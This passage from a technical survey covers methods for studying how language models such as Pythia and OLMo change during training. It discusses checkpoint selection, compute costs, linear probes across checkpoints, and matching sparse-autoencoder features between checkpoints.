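The scan takes little compute. Running the 3,577 openings from BLiMP through all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, at ten tokens per opening. Collecting activations for a single three-checkpoint crosscoder, at 400 million tokens per checkpoint, takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, over 200 times as much.

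Bayazit and colleagues report about 6 hours on one A100 for a two-checkpoint crosscoder and 12 for a three-checkpoint one. Covering the three intervals between the four chosen checkpoints with two-checkpoint crosscoders therefore takes about 18 GPU-hours, while covering all 153 intervals between Pythia's checkpoints would take about 920.

Downloading the checkpoints can take longer than running them. The main weights file in Ai2's OLMo-1B repository, *OLMo-1B-0724-hf*, is 4.71 gigabytes. At that size, the roughly 1,454 checkpoints in the series total 6.8 terabytes and would take 19 hours to download at 100 megabytes per second.

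### What the scan can miss

Checkpoints selected by scanning one task can miss the period that matters for another. Pythia-1B's agreement accuracy is stable from step 2,000, so the selection includes no checkpoints between that step and the end, a gap of almost 99% of training. Ge and colleagues studied induction features, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. In Pythia-6.9B, these mostly form between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If Pythia-1B is similar, the four checkpoints could show that induction features formed after step 2,000, but not when. Scanning with repeated sequences instead of agreement sentences might have led to a different selection. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions.

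Accuracy can also lag behind what the model has learned. He et al. found that Pythia-6.9B's activations distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while its answers on simple agreement sentences were still at chance. The similarity measure can pick up changes that accuracy misses, but it can miss changes too. In one small GPT-2 model, Xu et al. found a point early in training when activations for unrelated text all pointed in nearly the same direction. At such a point, the similarity between checkpoints mostly reflects that shared direction and could hide changes in individual features.

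Scanning for jumps is also less useful when change is gradual. OLMo-1B's activations kept changing from 33 billion to 3 trillion tokens without an obvious jump, so the scan didn't show which checkpoint to analyse next. A few evenly spaced checkpoints would cover such a stretch better.

### Other cheap signals

He and colleagues tested a signal that needs only the weights. They used the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns the model's last activation into a score for every possible next token. They subtracted the average row, found the ten directions along which the rows vary most, and measured how far these directions turned between consecutive checkpoints. The largest turn came in the interval ending at step 256 for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and at step 512 for Pythia-6.9B.

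This requires no text and no forward passes. Pythia-1B's matrix has 50,304 rows of 2,048 entries, so the main calculation takes about 2 × 50,304 × 2,048² = 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per checkpoint. All 154 checkpoints take 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute for the agreement scan. However, the signal peaked just before the period when He and colleagues' dictionaries showed the most reorganisation, so a researcher using it to choose checkpoints should include several on either side of the peak. The signal also covers only one matrix, and other parts of the model may change at other times.

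The loss on individual examples can also guide the choice of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues point to POLCA, a 2025 method by Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra that looks for transitions in the loss on groups of similar examples, which an average over all text can hide. Computing these losses takes only forward passes, so on a test set of similar size it should use about as much compute as the agreement scan.

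### How spacing changes the results

An analysis misses any feature that appears and disappears between two chosen checkpoints. If a feature lasts ℓ steps and starts at a random time, and the checkpoints are g steps apart, the chance that at least one checkpoint falls within its lifetime is ℓ/g, up to a maximum of 1. A feature lasting 3,000 steps therefore has a 21% chance of being detected with 14,000-step gaps, and is certain to be detected with 1,000-step gaps. As a result, sparse schedules make late training look more stable than it is.

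A selection of checkpoints can also miss temporary changes in features that survive. The Pythia-1B selection has no checkpoints between steps 64 and 512, so it would probably miss the dip around step 128 in features already present in the randomly initialised network.

Uneven spacing also distorts counts of new features at each checkpoint. If one lasting feature formed every 100 steps throughout training, ten new features would appear at each of Ge and colleagues' checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 9,000, and about 140 at each of the last few. This would look like a late burst of learning even though the rate never changed.

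Lifetimes have a similar problem. Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of chosen checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and report that most features formed during training last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The following cases show what such percentages mean on their schedule:

- A feature present from step 1,000 to the end appears at 21 of 32 checkpoints, or 66%, though it lasts for over 99% of training.
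- A feature present from step 14,000 to the end appears at 38% of checkpoints but lasts for 90% of training.
- A feature present from the start that disappears just after step 9,000 appears at 63% of checkpoints but lasts for only about 6% of training.

A lifetime above 60% is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, but a feature that disappears early can also reach it. Reporting lifetimes in steps or tokens would avoid this confusion.

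When He and colleagues trained four small models of their own, uneven checkpoint spacing affected their measurements of how feature directions changed. They saved checkpoints mostly at powers of two, but the training software also saved one near step 2,479, when a computing job reached its time limit. In three of the four models, feature directions seemed to turn most between that checkpoint and step 4,096. That interval was the longest in the schedule, at about 1,600 steps, while the one before it was under 450. He and colleagues therefore based their conclusions about timing on changes in decoder norm instead.

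Dividing each change by the length of its interval removes the simplest form of this error, but the result depends on the time scale. Suppose a feature turns by the same amount between steps 512 and 1,000 as between steps 130,000 and 143,000. The early change is 27 times as fast per step, but the late change is seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase in steps counts equally. The reorganisation measure from He and colleagues uses the logarithmic scale. Researchers who report when a model changes fastest should state which scale they used.

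Single checkpoints can be unusual too. Pythia-1B has an anomaly at step 116,000, one of the 32 checkpoints in He and colleagues' schedule. The nearest scheduled checkpoints are 14,000 steps away, so the schedule alone gives little indication of how long the anomaly lasted. Testing Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 would narrow down its duration.

Researchers can also use extra checkpoints to date a change more precisely. If a feature is absent at step 2,000 and present at step 143,000, a researcher can test a checkpoint near the middle, keep the half in which the feature appears, and repeat. Eight tests are enough to narrow the change to a 1,000-step interval. This works only if the feature appears once and stays, and the researcher needs a way to recognise the same feature at each checkpoint, such as a probe.

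### Limits set by the published checkpoints

Researchers can choose only from the checkpoints that developers saved. He et al. needed several checkpoints around step 1,000 and rejected nine public series, some for lacking early checkpoints. Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first training stage. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, apart. Pythia-1B had learned subject–verb agreement by 4 billion tokens. If TinyLlama and SmolLM3 learned it as early, their first checkpoints after the start of training came too late to show how it developed.

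The same limit affected Bayazit and colleagues' scan. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024) describes checkpoints every 1,000 steps over 3.05 trillion tokens. The roughly 1,454 checkpoints are therefore 2.1 billion tokens apart. The two earliest ones chosen for OLMo-1B appear to be the first two available after training began, so the scan could not have found an earlier transition.

BLOOM offers even less choice. BigScience's *BLOOM LM* (2022), a model card for intermediate checkpoints, lists eight: steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, then every 100,000 steps up to 600,000. The first three checkpoints chosen for BLOOM-1B match the first three steps on this list, at about 550,000 tokens per step. If that model follows the list, no checkpoint is available between 6 and 55 billion tokens, however strongly a scan suggests analysing one there.

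Some developers save checkpoints far more often. The Stanford GPT-2 models that Xu and colleagues studied have one every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000, including the range between 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has none. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* has one every 20 steps of its reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for correct answers. Researchers could study that stage in much finer detail than Pythia's pretraining, where most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

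## Training a probe at each checkpoint

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a constant, so a probe on Pythia-6.9B has 4,097 parameters, compared with 268 million for the SAE in the earlier example. Hundreds or thousands of labelled examples are usually enough to fit so few parameters, and almost all of the compute goes into running the model. Using the same labels at every checkpoint also removes the need to match features between checkpoints, but it limits the probe to properties that someone thought to label.

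### The cost of one probe

Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 sentence openings of ten tokens each. Running Pythia-6.9B on these 20,000 tokens takes 2 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁴) = 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Fitting the probe takes about 6 × 4,097 × 2,000 = 4.9 × 10⁷ FLOPs for each pass over the examples, so even 1,000 passes add 0.02% to the compute used to run the model.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
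| Weights per probe | 769 | 4,097 |
| Running the model, one checkpoint | 6.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Fitting the probe, one checkpoint | 9.2 × 10⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| One probe at each of 154 checkpoints | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| One SAE at each of 154 checkpoints | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| SAEs ÷ probes | 68,000 | 45,000 |

At the GPU speeds estimated earlier, the whole series for Pythia-6.9B would take 4 to 11 minutes. Downloading the checkpoints would again take longer, about 6 hours at 100 megabytes per second. The activations take up only 33 megabytes per layer per checkpoint, so a researcher can keep them and fit new probes later without running the model again. The same labels can be used at every checkpoint because the text doesn't change.

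Probing takes little compute. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and 20 of a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model, using 200 to 240 labelled sentence pairs per property. The main experiments took about six hours on one laptop.

A large set of tests takes more compute. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Probing Across Time*, 2021) ran five collections of tests on about 62 checkpoints from each of their training runs. They estimate that the tests used 345 kilowatt-hours, or 8% of the 4,104 they used to pretrain six small models.

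### Retrained and fixed probes

A researcher can train a new probe at every checkpoint to test whether a linear rule can predict the property from that checkpoint's activations. Or they can train one probe and apply it unchanged to the other checkpoints, to test whether the property still lies along the same direction.

Suppose making the subject plural adds (2, 0) to a two-entry activation at one checkpoint and (0, 2) at a later one. A probe fitted at the first checkpoint has weights (1, 0), so at the later one it gives singular and plural subjects the same score. A retrained probe has weights (0, 1) and separates them perfectly. The fixed probe fails because the direction has changed, even though the activation still contains the information about number.

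In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that the accuracy of fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of training. Dingeto then ran the same text through both checkpoints and fitted a matrix and a constant vector to map one set of activations to the other. This restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases, without any labels. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. For Pythia-6.9B, such a map would have 16.8 million weights, a sixteenth as many as the SAE, and would serve every probe at that layer.

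*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar failure in reconstructing activations, rather than reading a label, over most of Pythia-70M's training. A fit made at step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 at step 143,000, which is worse than always predicting the average activation. Rotating the activations to align the two checkpoints raised the explained variance to 0.73.

A fixed probe can also stay accurate after the direction separating the classes has moved a long way, so high accuracy doesn't show that the direction has stayed the same. Suppose the two classes start d′ standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, with the same normal spread in every direction and the threshold midway between them. Accuracy is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction separating the classes turns by an angle θ, the separation along the probe's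 direction falls to d′ cos θ. Starting from d′ = 6, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98% after a 45° turn and to 70% after 80°.

This may be why fixed probes often keep working after fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took harmful-request probes from four base models and applied them to fine-tuned successors, where they still worked although the direction had rotated. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the average loss in d′ for probes of a text's authorship was at most 0.15 at any depth between base and post-trained models.

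Late in pretraining, how well a probe keeps working at later checkpoints depends on the type of probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used non-linear probes to predict how well a model would do on benchmarks. One type, trained at step 200,000, still scored about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance. Another type's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

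A researcher can measure the change in direction itself by comparing the weights of retrained probes. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) trained 2,610 probes, covering nine tasks at 58 checkpoints in each of five BERT training runs. Each probe defines a small subspace of the activation space, and the study measured the angles between these subspaces. Angles within a single run included values of around 60°, while angles between runs with different seeds exceeded 80°, even though accuracy differed little. Two probes fitted to different halves of the data at one checkpoint would also differ somewhat, so a study of this kind needs the angle between them as a baseline.

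### Early studies and what they measured

Chiang and colleagues probed checkpoints of ALBERT, a small model, in 2020, and Liu and colleagues did the same for RoBERTa in 2021. Classifiers for linguistic properties such as parts of speech made 97% of their total improvement within the first 20% of RoBERTa's training. Scores on most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their peak, and the model never learned many of the reasoning tasks.

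Chiang and colleagues found that factual knowledge did not generally improve as training went on, but Liu and colleagues found that it did. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of tests, since Chiang and colleagues used part of a single collection of tests on which scores level off quickly.

They also trained classifiers on activations only for linguistic properties, and tested facts by having the model fill in a missing word. Part of the delay for facts could therefore be a lag between the model encoding a fact and being able to use it in an answer. This lag is unlikely to explain the whole delay, because results on tests of the model's own grammatical judgements also improved early.

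More recent work covers larger models and more checkpoints. In 2024, Qian and colleagues probed 360 checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Amber model for five properties related to trustworthiness, according to Reblitz-Richardson. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses seven pretraining checkpoints of a 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 model and the finished base model. A probe identifies which of nine sentences the researchers injected into the activations, and the study compares the probe's answer with the model's.

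### Information that the model's answers don't yet show

In *Learning to Read Out*, He and colleagues compared probes with answers throughout the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B. They built 320 sentence openings, such as "The keys to the cabinet", from 20 nouns in singular and plural form and eight phrases. At each of 32 checkpoints they took the activation at the last token, just before the unembedding matrix, and measured two accuracies:

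- **Encoded:** how often a logistic regression correctly predicts from the activation whether the subject is singular or plural. They fitted it five times, each time testing it on nouns left out of the fitting.
- **Expressed:** how often the model gives the correct verb a higher score than the incorrect one.

Chance is 50% for both. They can differ because the model's preference for "are" over "is" is

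h · (u_are − u_is)

where h is the activation and u_are and u_is are the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. If singular and plural activations differ in a direction at right angles to u_are − u_is, a probe can separate them while the model's preference ignores the difference.

In this comparison, as mentioned earlier, the probe was far ahead of the model's answers at step 512. He and colleagues then tested a broader set of tasks with a similar linear probe and got the following percentages.

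| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Answers, step 512 | Probe, step 2,000 | Answers, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 6.9B, agreement with more varied phrases | 43 | 95 | 49 | 100 | 90 |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60 | 63 | 48 | 85 | 90 |
| 1B, simple agreement | 45 | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1B, agreement with more varied phrases | 53 | 98 | 48 | 100 | 93 |
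| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 56 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 55 |

All five agreement rows show the gap, but for "himself" or "herself" the probe and the answers improve together, so the gap isn't a general feature of early training.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations. The step-0 probe shows that a random network reveals little for these tasks. Probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 56% on the agreement tasks. On simple agreement, probes given only the words of the prompt, or random numbers in place of activations, stayed near chance. He and colleagues also decoded the step-512 activations with the unembedding matrices of other intermediate checkpoints, but the best of these reached only 49% on simple agreement in Pythia-6.9B.

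The step-0 control matters most for tasks on which a probe is already accurate before training. In one such task, the model reads that Lisa and Jane went to a store and that Lisa gave someone a ring, and has to name Jane as the recipient. The step-0 probe identified the recipient with 93% accuracy, so the early gap on this task is not evidence of learning. On comparisons of two numbers, the step-0 probe reached 86%.

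The length of the delay is uncertain. For the first two tasks in the table, the gap is visible only at step 512. Pythia-6.9B's answers had improved by the next public checkpoint, step 1,000, about a billion tokens later.

He and colleagues also tested whether the learning rate of the output layer, the unembedding matrix, affects the gap. They trained models with 31 million weights that differed only in this rate, and had both the probe and the model predict how common the next token is. A lower rate produced a larger early gap. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal and quadrupled rates, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of the normal rate. This supports their explanation, though they trained only one model per setting. From step 2,048 onward, the models' own predictions were more accurate than the probe's, so a probe's accuracy is not an upper limit on what the activations encode.

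On some tasks, the probe still outperforms the model at the end of training. For agreement across a relative clause, the finished Pythia-6.9B gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one 75% of the time, while the probe reaches 100%. The correct verb is never the model's most likely token, so the model would write it less often than the 75% suggests.

A date based on answers alone can therefore be too late. Checking takes very little extra work, because a scan like Bayazit and colleagues' already records activations on suitable sentences.

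### What the accuracy curve can hide

The examples determine what a probe tracks, which can be narrower than the label suggests. Reblitz-Richardson's first set for moral content contained pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probe's average accuracy passed 70% at step 1,000. But a classifier that only counted words reached 86% on the same set, so the early step mostly shows when the activations began to separate morally loaded words. In a second set, the moral difference depended on context, as in lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Accuracy there passed 70% at about step 5,000, with individual seeds ranging from 4,000 to 7,000.

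Accuracy can also stop being informative. On the first set, it reached 94% by step 4,000 and barely changed through step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the activations and measured how much the probe could tolerate. That amount fell from 18.3 to 4.7 over this period, mostly because the size of the activations changed. Relative to that size, it rose from 13.8 to 15.0, which gives little sign of further change.

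Falling probe accuracy is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't by itself show that the activations have become less organised. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probes for a word's dictionary form became less accurate as OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B trained, while probes for its inflection, such as singular or plural, stayed accurate. Over the same period, the gap in accuracy between the real tasks and control tasks widened.

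### One probe for every feature

Probing starts to take substantial compute when a researcher wants thousands of probes for rare properties. Ge and colleagues trained a probe for each of a crosscoder's 6,144 features at each of 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, for a total of 196,608 probes. They trained each probe on 100 million tokens to predict whether its feature was active, and used the probes to check that decoder norms reflect how strongly a feature is present.

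If all the probes at a checkpoint share one forward pass, the compute per checkpoint is

- 2 × (1.6 × 10⁸) × 10⁸ = 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for running the model;
- 6 × 769 × 6,144 × 10⁸ = 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for training the probes.

This is over 5,000 times the compute for the single probe in the earlier example, almost entirely because of the extra text. Rare features need that much text because a feature active on one token in 10,000 would supply only two positive examples in 20,000 tokens, compared with about 10,000 in 100 million. The probes have to share a forward pass, since running the model separately for each one would take 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs over the 32 checkpoints, or 22 times the compute of pretraining.

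With one probe per feature, the probes together have about as many weights as an SAE's encoder, so much of the saving is lost. They also can't replace the dictionary, because their labels come from the crosscoder's feature activations.

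## Training separate dictionaries and matching their features afterwards

Finding properties that nobody has thought to label requires a dictionary. The most direct method is to train a separate SAE at each chosen checkpoint and compare their features afterwards. This doesn't reduce the compute needed for each dictionary, so researchers have limited the total by using few checkpoints, small models or short training runs. Comparing the finished dictionaries takes little compute, but a wrong match can be mistaken for something the model learned or lost.

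### Comparing whole populations of features

Some questions can be answered without matching features across checkpoints. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, asked when a bilingual model starts to connect English and Japanese. They trained an SAE with 32,768 features on the middle layer of a 1.8-billion-weight model at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. They used the texts that most activated each feature to class it as English, Japanese or mixed, with 90% of the text as the cutoff for a single language.

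The share of mixed features fell and later rose again. Early mixed features responded to seemingly random fragments of both languages. By step 10,000, the examples include a feature for the English word "known" and another for a Japanese word for equipment. By the end of training, mixed features responded to the same idea in both languages, such as passages that define a term. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model first learns each language separately and then connects them.

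Comparing percentages avoids the matching problem because a percentage doesn't depend on how the features are numbered. Its precision depends on how many features the researchers classify. Inaba and colleagues sorted all 32,768 features by language automatically, but they judged by hand how abstract the first 100 at each checkpoint were. The order of features is arbitrary, so the first 100 serve as a random sample, with a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

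The published version, *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five models, from 150 million to 3.7 billion weights, and replaces the hand judgements with automatic measures. In the middle of the largest model, the share of mixed features fell between 400 million and 4 billion training tokens, then recovered. Training one SAE on 100 million tokens took 20 minutes on an A100 for the smallest model and 90 minutes for the largest. For the largest model, training an SAE on one layer at each of 154 checkpoints would take 231 GPU-hours.

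Percentages don't show which features changed. If the mixed share rises from 30% to 50%, English features may have begun to respond to Japanese too, or new bilingual features may have replaced them. To test whether the late bilingual features matter, Inaba and colleagues rebuilt the finished model's activations from 5,000 bilingual features only and added a tenth of the result to the activations of a checkpoint taken at about 40 billion tokens. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 22.43 to 21.96. Adding English features instead lowered it to 22.28, and adding Japanese features lowered it to 22.17. The bilingual features therefore carry information the earlier model could use, but the experiment doesn't show which earlier features they developed from.

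### Matching step by step

To follow individual features, a researcher has to pair them up:

1. Choose a measure of similarity. One option is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions. Another is to run the same sample of text through both checkpoints, record how active each feature is on every token, and correlate the two lists.
2. Calculate the similarity of every feature in one dictionary to every feature in the other.
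3. Choose partners. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature its most similar counterpart, even if another feature has the same one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
4. Reject pairs below a threshold. An earlier feature left without a partner counts as having died, and a later one as newly born.
5. Repeat this for each pair of consecutive checkpoints and join the matches into chains, or lineages.

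Suppose the dictionary at step 10,000 has features A, B and C, the dictionary at step 20,000 has features 1, 2 and 3, and the features have the following similarities.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs features A and B from the earlier checkpoint with feature 1 from the later one, and C with 3. A similarity threshold of 0.5 rejects the match between C and 3, so C is counted as having disappeared and 2 and 3 as new, while A and B seem to have merged.

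Of the six possible one-to-one pairings, A–2, B–1, C–3 has the highest total similarity, 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05. A–1, B–2, C–3 totals 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.60. A is matched with its second most similar feature because B has no other good match. The threshold then removes C–3, so A and B survive and only 3 is new. The same table gives a merger under one rule and two stable features under the other, and only the text on which the features are active could help decide which result is right.

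Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two rules on SAEs that differed only in seed, using decoder directions and a threshold of 0.7. The rules matched nearly the same features, with an overlap of 0.978 (the number of features matched by both rules divided by the number matched by either). This overlap doesn't depend on which partner each feature got. In the example above, both rules match A and B, so the overlap is 1 even though the rules give A different partners. The result supports using the simpler rule to count surviving features, but it is weaker support for using that rule to build lineages. The test also didn't involve different checkpoints of a model.

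Chains add a further problem, because similarity isn't passed on reliably from link to link. If two consecutive links have correlations r and s, the correlation between the two ends can be as low as

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If two links each have a similarity of 0.5, the similarity between the first and last features could be as low as −0.5, so they could respond to quite different text. With two links at 0.9, it is at least 0.62. Comparing the first and last features of each chain directly would catch such drift.

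A chain of matches can also break when the feature is still there. If matching finds a surviving feature 90% of the time at each step, and misses are independent, 53% of chains remain unbroken after six steps but only 4% after 31. Spacing checkpoints more closely makes each match easier but adds more steps at which matching can fail.

### What matching costs

The table below applies these steps to the earlier worked examples, with one SAE per layer and 20,000 sampled tokens for the correlations. It gives compute in FLOPs, except for the Hungarian algorithm, which is measured in basic steps.

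| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | 24,576 | 32,768 |
| Pairs of features to compare | 604 million | 1.07 billion |
| All cosine similarities | 9.3 × 10¹¹ | 8.8 × 10¹² |
| All correlations | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 4.3 × 10¹³ |
| Running the model on the sample, per checkpoint | 6.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Hungarian algorithm, worst case | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Training one SAE, for comparison | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

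Calculating the similarities takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the SAEs, and the results fit in 2.4 or 4.3 gigabytes of memory.

The Hungarian algorithm is slower than its step count suggests, because many of its steps must run one after another. At a billion steps per second, the worst case for Pythia-160M is about 4 hours per pair of dictionaries. Twelve layers and 153 intervals between checkpoints make 1,836 pairs, or about 7,500 processor-hours. Real data usually needs fewer steps than the worst case. Nearest-neighbour matching only has to find the largest number in each row, which takes about a second. Leaving out rarely active features also greatly shortens the matching, because the Hungarian algorithm's worst-case running time grows with the cube of the dictionary width. With 900 features per dictionary, even the worst case takes less than a second.

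### Which similarity to use

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions when a feature's direction turns but the feature stays active on the same text. After a 90° turn, the decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0, so the feature seems to have disappeared, but the correlation is still 1. Because of the sharp turn around step 1,000, decoder directions are unreliable for matching features in Pythia across that period, unless the researcher first aligns the two checkpoints' activations.

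High cosine similarity between decoder directions can also be weak evidence that two features are the same. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) studied SAEs during their own training, while the language model stayed fixed. Yang compared activation patterns instead because, in dictionaries with more features than the activation has entries, almost all matches by decoder direction score close to the maximum.

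Yang's experiment also provides a rare check on matching, because each feature keeps its number throughout a single SAE's training. The true partner of feature 17 at an early step is feature 17 at the end. For each feature, Yang measured how consistently its most activating tokens belonged to one part of speech, such as nouns. At step 46, before the features had stabilized, a feature's consistency had almost no correlation with its final value (0.03). The correlation rose to about 0.30 when Yang instead used the Hungarian algorithm to pair early and final features by activation pattern.

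The algorithm paired features with similar activation patterns, and the part-of-speech measure comes from those same patterns, so some agreement was guaranteed. For the same reason, a researcher who matches features by activation can't cite similar top texts or labels as independent proof that the matches are right.

A suitable threshold depends on the type of SAE. Yang matched the activation patterns of nearly untrained SAEs to those of the finished ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.13 for a TopK SAE and 0.68 for one with a sparsity penalty, in which about 1,000 of the 2,048 features were active on each token. A threshold of 0.5 would accept typical pairs from the second SAE even though their features did not yet correspond. This is partly because cosine similarity counts any overlap. Two unrelated features that are each active at equal strength on a random half of the tokens have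 a cosine similarity of 0.5. Their correlation is 0, because correlation first subtracts each feature's average.

Correlations between features are unreliable when the text sample is too small. If two features are each active on only two tokens in the sample and share one of them, their correlation is about 0.5. With a sample of 20,000 tokens, researchers therefore have to exclude rare features or accept many accidental matches.

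### Features that split or merge

The number of features an SAE uses for one concept depends partly on its settings. Inaba and colleagues note that a dictionary may split one concept into several features if it is too wide or has too many features active at once, and may merge several concepts into one feature if it is too small. Even with the same settings at every checkpoint, a concept may occupy one feature in one dictionary and three in the next.

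A simple case shows how matching handles this. Suppose a feature is active at equal strength on a small share of tokens, and at the next checkpoint m features divide those tokens equally. Each new feature then has a correlation of about 1/√m with the old one:

| Number of new features | Correlation with the old feature | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | One survivor, one birth |
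| 3 | 0.58 | One survivor, two births |
| 4 | just under 0.50 | One death, four births |
| 5 | 0.45 | One death, five births |

In every row, the earlier and later dictionaries cover the same text. One-to-one matching cannot record a split, because it allows the old feature only one successor. Nearest-neighbour matching can record a split if it pairs each later feature with its closest earlier one, since several later features can then share a match. Pairing each earlier feature with its closest later one reveals mergers. Neither direction reliably detects an unequal split. If one new feature fires on 90% of the old feature's tokens and another on the remaining 10%, their correlations with the old feature are about 0.95 and 0.32, so the smaller one looks unrelated.

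A better test for splits is containment, the share of one feature's active tokens on which the other is also active. Both parts of the unequal split score 100% against the old feature. Very broad features contain many narrow ones by chance, so the score must be compared with the overlap expected from how often each feature is active.

### About 50 lasting features in Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed use of matching on language-model checkpoints in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained 56 separate SAEs, covering four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched features by the correlation of their activations on 20,000 tokens, using the Hungarian algorithm and a threshold of 0.5. They counted a lineage as lasting if it was stable in at least four of the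 six checkpoints after step 0, and found 51 such lineages in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M.

Training the SAEs took very little compute. Each was trained on 256,000 activations (4,000 batches of 64), about 3,000 times fewer than in the worked examples. By the formula used earlier, all 28 SAEs for Pythia-160M together took about 0.001% of the model's pretraining compute. But each SAE had 49,152 features and allowed 32 to be active at once, so the average feature was active only about 167 times during training, which was probably too little data for most features to converge.

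Stecher and colleagues followed only features active on at least 0.5% of the sample. At the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M, 2,408 features across the four layers met this threshold, about 1.2% of the total. The findings therefore concern frequently active features and provide little evidence about the narrow ones that make up most of a dictionary.

#### When the lasting features appear

In Pythia-160M, 37 of the 51 lasting features were present by step 1,000, as were 29 of the 49 in Pythia-410M. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the model largely fixes this group in the first 1% of training. The definition favours early features, though, because a lineage must start by step 40,000 to be present at four of the six checkpoints. They also report that a stricter definition strengthens the result, because all 37 features present at every checkpoint had formed by step 1,000. But this is true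 by definition, since the first checkpoint is at step 1,000.

Features active on a wide range of text at step 1,000 were far more likely to last than narrow ones. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Some of this difference may come from the method, because broad features provide more data for training the SAE and for estimating correlations.

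For the lasting features, activation patterns at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with the final ones, while decoder directions were nearly unrelated to the final directions. Stecher and colleagues infer that what a feature responds to settles before its direction does. The comparison is slightly uneven because they selected these features for correlated activations but not for similar directions. The change in direction is better supported, because Ge and colleagues also found it with a crosscoder.

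Six measures of a feature's activity at step 1,000 also partly predicted which features would last. About 80% of the time, a randomly chosen lasting feature scored higher than a randomly chosen one that did not last. But lasting features are so rare that only four of the 37 highest-scoring candidates in Pythia-160M lasted.

#### What happens when they are removed

To test whether the lasting features matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from the four layers at once and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. They repeated this with two comparison groups of about the same size. The first contained short-lived features from the same layers that were also broad, meaning their active tokens covered those of many narrower features. The second contained features that covered no others but were active about as often as the lasting ones. The table gives the rise in loss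 in nats, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but short-lived | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Covering no others | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats means the model's probability for the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Removing the lasting features clearly does the most damage in Pythia-410M, but in Pythia-160M the intervals for lasting and short-lived features overlap considerably. The comparison groups also rank differently in the two models, so breadth alone doesn't explain the damage. Removing features one at a time showed no difference between broad and narrow ones.

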